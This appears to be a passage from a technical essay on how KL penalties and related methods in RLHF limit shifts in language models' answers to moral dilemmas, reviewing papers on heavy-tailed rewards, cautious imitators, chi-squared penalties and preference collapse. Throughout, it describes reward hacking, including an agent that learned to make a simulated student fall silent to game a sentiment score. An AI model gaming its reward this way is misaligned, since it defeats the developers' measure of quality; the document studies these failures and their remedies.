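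The evidence from language models is mixed. *RL's Razor* gives some reason to expect little change. But in the experiment by Seawell and colleagues, GRPO on coding data with β at 0.1 halved a model's score for concern about animals. The model may just have become worse at answering questions in general, though.

Smaller penalties and repeated resets shift moral answers by the same arithmetic as any others, provided that the reward differs between those answers and training gets close to the best policy. It isn't known how much ordinary rewards differ between moral answers. The experiment proposed earlier would help measure this, and researchers could add a series of resets to it. If the theory is right, the log-odds of saving the pigs should rise by the same amount at each stage.

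## When a small KL divergence is not enough, and what can be added

Developers usually log the KL divergence as one average over many prompts, and a small average can hide a complete reversal on a few of them. Suppose one training prompt in 10,000 is a rescue dilemma, and π0 saves the pigs 2% of the time. If the trained model always saves them, the divergence on those prompts is 3.91 nats, but the overall average rises by only 0.0004 nats. The penalty still works, because training weighs each prompt's divergence against the reward on that same prompt. But developers would probably miss so small a rise in the log, and a controller that adjusts β to hold the average at a target would barely react to it. Developers could fix this with almost no extra work by keeping a set of dilemmas and recording how often the model gives each verdict.

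Other failures are harder to fix, because the divergence can be small on the dilemma itself.

### Rewards with heavy tails

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the reward as true quality plus an error, and study the effect of the KL penalty when the error is heavy-tailed. They prove that if the rewards of π0's responses have a heavy tail, a policy can have an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence from π0 as small as you like.

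For example, suppose that under π0 the chance of a reward above t is P(r > t) = t⁻² for every t above 1, which makes the average reward 2. A reward above 10,000 then turns up once in 100 million responses. Take a policy that raises this chance to one in 1,000 and shrinks all the other probabilities slightly to make room. Its KL divergence is

0.001 × ln( 10⁻³/10⁻⁸ ) + 0.999 × ln( 0.999/(1 − 10⁻⁸) ) = 0.0115 − 0.0010,

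or about 0.011 nats. One response in 1,000 now earns more than 10,000, so the expected reward rises by at least 10. (With this tail it rises by about 20, because the rewards above 10,000 average 20,000.) At β = 0.1, the penalty for this is 0.001.

Going further out along the tail makes the same gain even cheaper:

| Threshold t | Chance of r > t under π0 | Chance under the new policy | Rise in expected reward | KL(π‖π0), in nats |
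|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | about 20 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | about 20 | 0.011 |
| 1 million | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | about 20 | 0.00015 |

This works because the gain is the new probability times t, while the KL divergence is roughly the new probability times a logarithm of t. If the tail were exponential, with P(r > t) = e⁻ᵗ, the KL divergence would grow as fast as the gain, and the change in the middle row would require about 10 nats.

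The result applies to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text, and token probabilities can produce any distribution over finished texts. If true quality is light-tailed, a tiny divergence can't raise it much. The policy then gets an enormous reward without being any better than π0. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

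"Catastrophic" means the improvement vanishes, not that the model does harm. The policy with a divergence of 0.011 nats behaves like π0 99.9% of the time, so its verdict on the fire hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues also accept that training may never find such a policy. They think the problem is more likely when developers hold the divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Training can then keep raising the reward by exploiting increasingly extreme errors, and stay within the target by letting the quality of the other responses fall.

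A quantilizer only partly avoids the problem. Kwa and colleagues also study an agent that samples only from responses above a reward threshold. They find that if the error has a sufficiently heavy tail, the average quality of those responses falls back to π0's as the threshold rises. The quantilizer's limit on harm would still hold, but its advantage over π0 would disappear.

Light tails are an exception. If quality and error are both light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, the best policy's quality grows without limit as β falls. Without independence, this can fail. Suppose quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward contains errors only for responses whose quality is within one standard deviation of the average, where the errors are large. The responses with the highest rewards are then nearly all mediocre ones whose errors raised their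 reward. The paper gives their average quality in the limit as 0, while we calculate 1, but in either case it stops rising. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a link between error and quality explains the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured.

The researchers tested two open reward models for heavy tails, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. The scores looked roughly like a bell curve for the smaller model on random tokens and for Starling on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling overrated. Using the best one 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the reward by less than 0.03, whereas the gains in the table required little divergence. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, and these models scored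 general helpfulness.

A reward that counts animals could have a tail, but only if the response can change the number of animals. In the fire example, the prompt fixes the number of pigs, so the reward for the verdict has only two values and no tail. If a prompt instead asks for a plan to help animals, the model can claim that its plan will spare any number of them, and a grader that adds up welfare without checking the claim will give a reward as large as the claim. For insects or krill, the number can run into the trillions. If the probability that π0 claims more than t animals falls as t⁻², the table applies exactly.

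Rewarding the logarithm of the number makes the tail exponential, but for β below 0.5 the penalized objective still has no maximum, because each further step along the tail adds more reward than penalty. A firm upper limit on the reward works at any β, but the reward then stops responding to very large numbers. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that would ignore huge gains and losses if its rewards were clipped. They did not train any models with a bounded reward, on moral questions or otherwise.

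### A reference that only imitates people

Even with a perfect reward limit, the penalty only keeps the policy near π0, which imitates the people who wrote its training text. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can be close to π0 without being close to those people.

Part of the reason is the direction of the divergence. Pretraining makes KL(people‖imitator) small, which mainly penalizes the imitator for neglecting things that people do. Suppose the imitator matches people except that 1% of the time it takes an action they never take. KL(people‖imitator) is then only ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats. If the policy is identical to the imitator, KL(policy‖imitator) is zero, but KL(policy‖people) is infinite because the policy sometimes does what people never do. KL(policy‖people) can therefore be arbitrarily large even when the other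 two divergences are small.

Their main theorem is about unprecedented situations. It assumes an ideal imitator that weighs every computable hypothesis about how people behave. Each extra bit in the program that describes a hypothesis halves that hypothesis's initial weight.

1. Take any hypothesis about people, and some event that has never happened.
2. Construct a twin hypothesis in which people behave the same until the event, and from then on do whatever earns a near-maximal reward.
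3. The twin's program is longer only by the bits needed to describe the event, the reward and a few other details. If that is 15 bits, the twin starts with at least 1/32,768 of the original's weight.
4. No data from before the event can tell the two apart, so the twin keeps its share however much data the imitator sees.
5. When the event happens, a policy can follow the twin. Its total KL divergence from the imitator is at most the logarithm of that share, about 10.4 nats for 15 bits, no matter how long it carries on.

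More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this raises the safe limit on KL extraordinarily slowly. They also ran an experiment, because real language models are not ideal imitators.

In the experiment, an agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral, an open pretrained model, wrote the student's. The agent's reward was a sentiment classifier's score for how positive the student's replies were. Mixtral also served as π0. Instead of a KL penalty, the agent had a strict KL limit of 10 or 20 nats over each 256-token conversation.

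With a KL limit of 20 nats, the agent, acting as the teacher, learned to say nothing. The student then gave empty replies, which count as neutral and earn 0.5 out of 1. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more empty replies. Starting the silence used much of the allowed divergence, but continuing it added almost none, because Mixtral readily continues a simple pattern. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent stayed silent only part of the time. GPT-3.5 preferred the untrained model's conversations to the agent's 85% of the time at 10 nats and 89% at 20.

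A KL budget of 10 nats allows behavior that π0 shows about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly responds to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent diverged more from people than from π0, the model that imitates them. With the same budget, longer conversations had less divergence per token but at least as large a share of empty replies. Developers should therefore track the total divergence rather than the average per token.

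The same gap could appear in dilemmas with numbers that nobody has written about. Suppose a fire threatens a stranger and a billion krill, and only 1% of adults would save the krill. If π0 was trained on almost no relevant text, it might save them 30% of the time. A policy that always saves the krill is then 4.61 nats from the adults but only 1.20 nats from π0. At β = 0.1, a reward difference of 0.08 is enough to make this model evenly split, compared with 0.46 for a model that matched the adults.

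Adding up welfare is also a short rule, which an open-minded imitator would be slow to dismiss. But "always save the human" is just as short, and most of the models in the boat dilemmas followed it. Cohen and colleagues' argument implies that a policy can adopt either rule in a new situation with little KL divergence, and that the reward determines which one it adopts.

Their remedy is a more cautious imitator. It keeps every hypothesis about people that is still reasonably likely, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. With the remaining probability it asks for help. Suppose three hypotheses about the krill remain:

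| | Save the krill | Save the stranger | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 1% | 99% | |
| Hypothesis B | 20% | 80% | |
| Hypothesis C | 50% | 50% | |
| Cautious imitator | 1% | 50% | 49% |

As long as the true hypothesis is among those it keeps, the cautious imitator is never more likely than people are to take a given action. A policy's divergence from the imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from people, so limiting the first also limits the second. In the krill case, asking for help could mean running the survey that nobody has run.

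One drawback is that someone has to answer the cautious imitator's requests, though Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that these become rare over time. The exact method also cannot be computed. They suggest approximating it with an ensemble of models, but are reluctant to endorse that where a catastrophe is possible. They report no experiments with the cautious imitator, on moral questions or anything else.

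*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a related method that draws a response from one of several existing models, chosen at random, and is less likely to accept it if some of the models assign it a low probability. After a fixed number of rejections, the method gives no answer. If the three hypotheses in the table were three models, the strictest version with a single try would give exactly the last row, with "no answer" in place of "ask for help". But models trained on much the same text may all omit the krill.

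### Penalizing the ratio instead of its logarithm

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio π(y)/π0(y), so one rare answer can become thousands of times likelier while the divergence rises only modestly. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio itself.

For a 0.1-quantilizer, the average ratio is 10. Adding a limit of 10 on the average ratio to the earlier comparison gives these ceilings for a single answer:

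| Limit on the policy | An answer π0 gives once in 10,000 | An answer π0 gives once in a million |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of 2.30 nats | at most 32% | at most 20% |
| Average ratio of 10 | at most 3% | at most 0.3% |
| Every ratio at most 10 (quantilizer) | at most 0.1% | at most 0.001% |

The chi-squared limit is between the other two. Unlike a KL limit, it restricts how much larger the reward model's error can be on the new policy's responses than on π0's. If the reward model's root-mean-square error on π0's responses is 0.1, its average error on the responses of a policy with an average ratio of 10 is at most 0.1 × √10, or about 0.32.

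Huang and colleagues apply both penalties with the same β. The ratio w for a response with reward r then satisfies

w + ln w = ( r − c )/β,

where c is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With the KL penalty alone, the left side would be just ln w, and the ratio would grow exponentially with the reward. With both penalties, it grows roughly in proportion to the reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no ratio can exceed 1 + 1/β, which is 11 at β = 0.1. The corresponding cap for the KL penalty alone is about 22,000.

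This makes a large difference in the fire example. If π0 saves the pigs 2% of the time, and saving them earns 1 more, the best policy at β = 0.1 saves them 17% of the time instead of 99.8%. But if π0 saves them 23% of the time, the best policy still saves them 99% of the time. Like the quantilizer's cap, this one protects only against answers that are rare under π0.

Developers can use χPO by changing one line of DPO. Huang and colleagues tested it on summaries of Reddit posts. With β at 0.05 and one pass through the data, χPO and DPO did about equally well, with win rates of 56.5% and 55.8%. With β at 0.005 and four passes, χPO's win rate was still 51.6%, but DPO's fell to 0.5%. So the benefit appears mainly when training is too aggressive. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) implemented χPO themselves in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* and found it level with DPO on summaries and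 slightly worse on film reviews. A stronger penalty also discourages good answers that are rare. Huang and colleagues know of no way to choose the best β from data. Nobody seems to have tried χPO on moral dilemmas.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use the Rényi divergences, a family of measures that includes all three limits in the table. Order 1 is the KL divergence, order 2 is the logarithm of the average ratio, and at infinite order only the largest ratio counts. A developer can choose any order in between.

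In the heavy-tailed example, the average ratio is about 101 in every row of the table, so moving further out along the tail no longer achieves the gain with a smaller divergence. It would if the tail were heavier than t⁻². Zhang and colleagues prove a guarantee for tails heavier than exponential but lighter than any power of t, so it does not cover this example. In their experiments, with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with deliberate attacks on the reward, higher orders reduced extreme rewards and kept the measured reward closer to the true one than KL did. These tests did not involve moral judgments either.

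### Losing the minority's answer

A penalty can also fail when the reward is accurate and π0 matches the public. Suppose 77% of adults would save one human over 100 pigs and 23% would not (counting the undecided as before), and that π0 and the graders split the same way. The reward model learns the graders' log-odds, so the reward difference is ln(77/23), or 1.21. At β = 1, the best policy adds this to π0's log-odds, which are also 1.21, and the share of answers that would not save the human falls from 23% to 8%. At β = 0.1, it falls to about two in a million.

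*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme form of this effect "preference collapse". The majority's view affects the policy once through π0 and again, with weight 1/β, through the reward. Training on honest labels from ordinary people may therefore be another reason why finished models almost never let the human drown.

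Xiao and colleagues argue that switching to chi-squared or a similar divergence does not remove the bias, because the result still depends on π0. Their repair, preference matching, drops π0 and rewards variety instead. Training maximizes the average of

r(y) − ln π(y),

and the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r(y)). If there are just two responses, their odds are then exactly the graders' odds. A model whose graders split 77 to 23 answers 77 to 23. Likewise, if 73% of labels favored saving the pigs, the model would save them 73% of the time, and not 99.8% as in the earlier example with β at 0.1.

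Without π0, though, nothing keeps the text readable. One small model's perplexity, a measure of how improbable its text is, reached 2,344, compared with about 7 under the KL penalty. Xiao and colleagues therefore use the variety bonus only for responses with at least a certain probability under π0, and keep the KL penalty for the rest. On their own measure of mismatch with the reward model's preferences, this version improved on standard training by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for the smaller OPT-1.3B. The data were general conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, not dilemmas with known survey results.

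Preference matching also matches the odds between individual texts, though the same verdict can be written in many ways. If there are twice as many acceptable ways to write "save the pigs" as "save the stranger", the odds of saving the pigs double for no moral reason. The method also matches the preferences of the graders, who may not resemble the public, and removes most of the protection that π0 provided against their influence.

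*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proposes a compromise that separately weights the KL penalty's two effects, favoring responses that are likely under π0 and favoring variety. If variety has a weight of 2 and likelihood under π0 a weight of 1, the policy's log-odds are the average of π0's and the graders'. If π0 and the graders are both split 77 to 23, the policy is too. The extra variety also affects the wording, so the text may become less coherent.

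### Correcting the reward

Developers use the penalty partly because they distrust the reward, so another approach is to make the reward more trustworthy. Xu and colleagues further trained an ordinary reward model against a best-of-64 sampler. They trained it to score the sampler's picks low relative to ordinary responses while still predicting the labelers' recorded choices. This made the reward model pessimistic about responses that the labels don't support. They then trained a model with PPO to write summaries, with and without a KL penalty, and had another language model compare the results with human-written summaries.

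| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate against human summaries | KL(π‖π0), in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | no | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | no | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that a pessimistic reward makes the penalty unnecessary. That seems right for summaries, although the best result is barely ahead of ordinary training with a penalty. They tested a model with only 1 billion parameters on summaries and film reviews.

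I would not extend the conclusion to moral judgments. The unpenalized policy moved 114 nats, and reversing the verdict on the fire takes fewer than 4. Pessimism guards against errors in predicting the labelers' preferences. But if the labelers really do prefer answers that add up welfare, a pessimistic reward model will learn that preference too, and without a penalty nothing limits how far the policy moves toward such answers.

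Developers can also look for the reward's mistakes before they train on it. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to post-train on a surrogate* that an automated judge can be accurate on typical responses but badly overrate a few rare ones. Suppose one response in 1,000 is bad but the judge scores it 1 point higher than the good ones. A check of 200 ordinary samples has only an 18% chance of including a bad response, yet after training at β = 0.1, 96% of the responses would be bad.

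Their solution is to have people instead label samples from a model already trained against the judge, with extra weight on its rarer responses, since any overrated answers will have gathered there. Developers then correct the judge and start again from the original model. This reduced exploitation of the judge's errors in writing clinical notes and in a test of sycophancy, where labels on ordinary samples had not. The method requires an extra training run and expert labels, and the theory assumes that the judge is not too far from the truth, which developers usually can't verify. It hasn't been tried on the fire example, but it would suit it well because people could judge the answers that training had made common.

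*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) presents a third method, which steers training towards regions where small changes to the model hardly affect the reward, because reward models are more accurate there. This method did better than a KL penalty on general helpfulness and mathematics. The paper also finds that resetting the reference model leads to such regions, which gives developers another reason to reset it, even though resets let moral answers drift.

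### Selecting answers at run time

Developers can also leave π0 unchanged and select among its answers when someone asks a question. A practical version of a quantilizer draws 100 responses, keeps the ten with the highest scores, and picks one of them at random. Each draw has at most a one-in-ten chance of being picked, so no answer becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under π0. Best-of-10 has the same cap and needs a tenth of the samples, but it always picks the response with the highest score, even if that score is wrong.

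Some evidence suggests that trusting the top score less is useful. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) tunes how strongly best-of-n selects for high scores, so that it stops before overoptimization begins. Finding that point requires some information about true quality. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests the idea on models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions at a time. Without selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely. Spreading the choice over several high-scoring actions raised this by 8 or 9 percentage points, but spreading it too widely lost most of the gain. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of unusual responses before selection and tests this on mathematics and reasoning problems.

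With selection, developers can compute the cap for moral dilemmas in advance and don't need to trust the training process. But each answer takes more compute, 100 times as much in the example above, and developers give up whatever reinforcement learning would have added. They could reduce the extra compute by using selection only on prompts that a classifier flags as moral dilemmas, but then the cap would not apply to any dilemma the classifier missed. None of these studies tested selection on welfare trade-offs, although the experiment would take relatively little compute because it needs no training.
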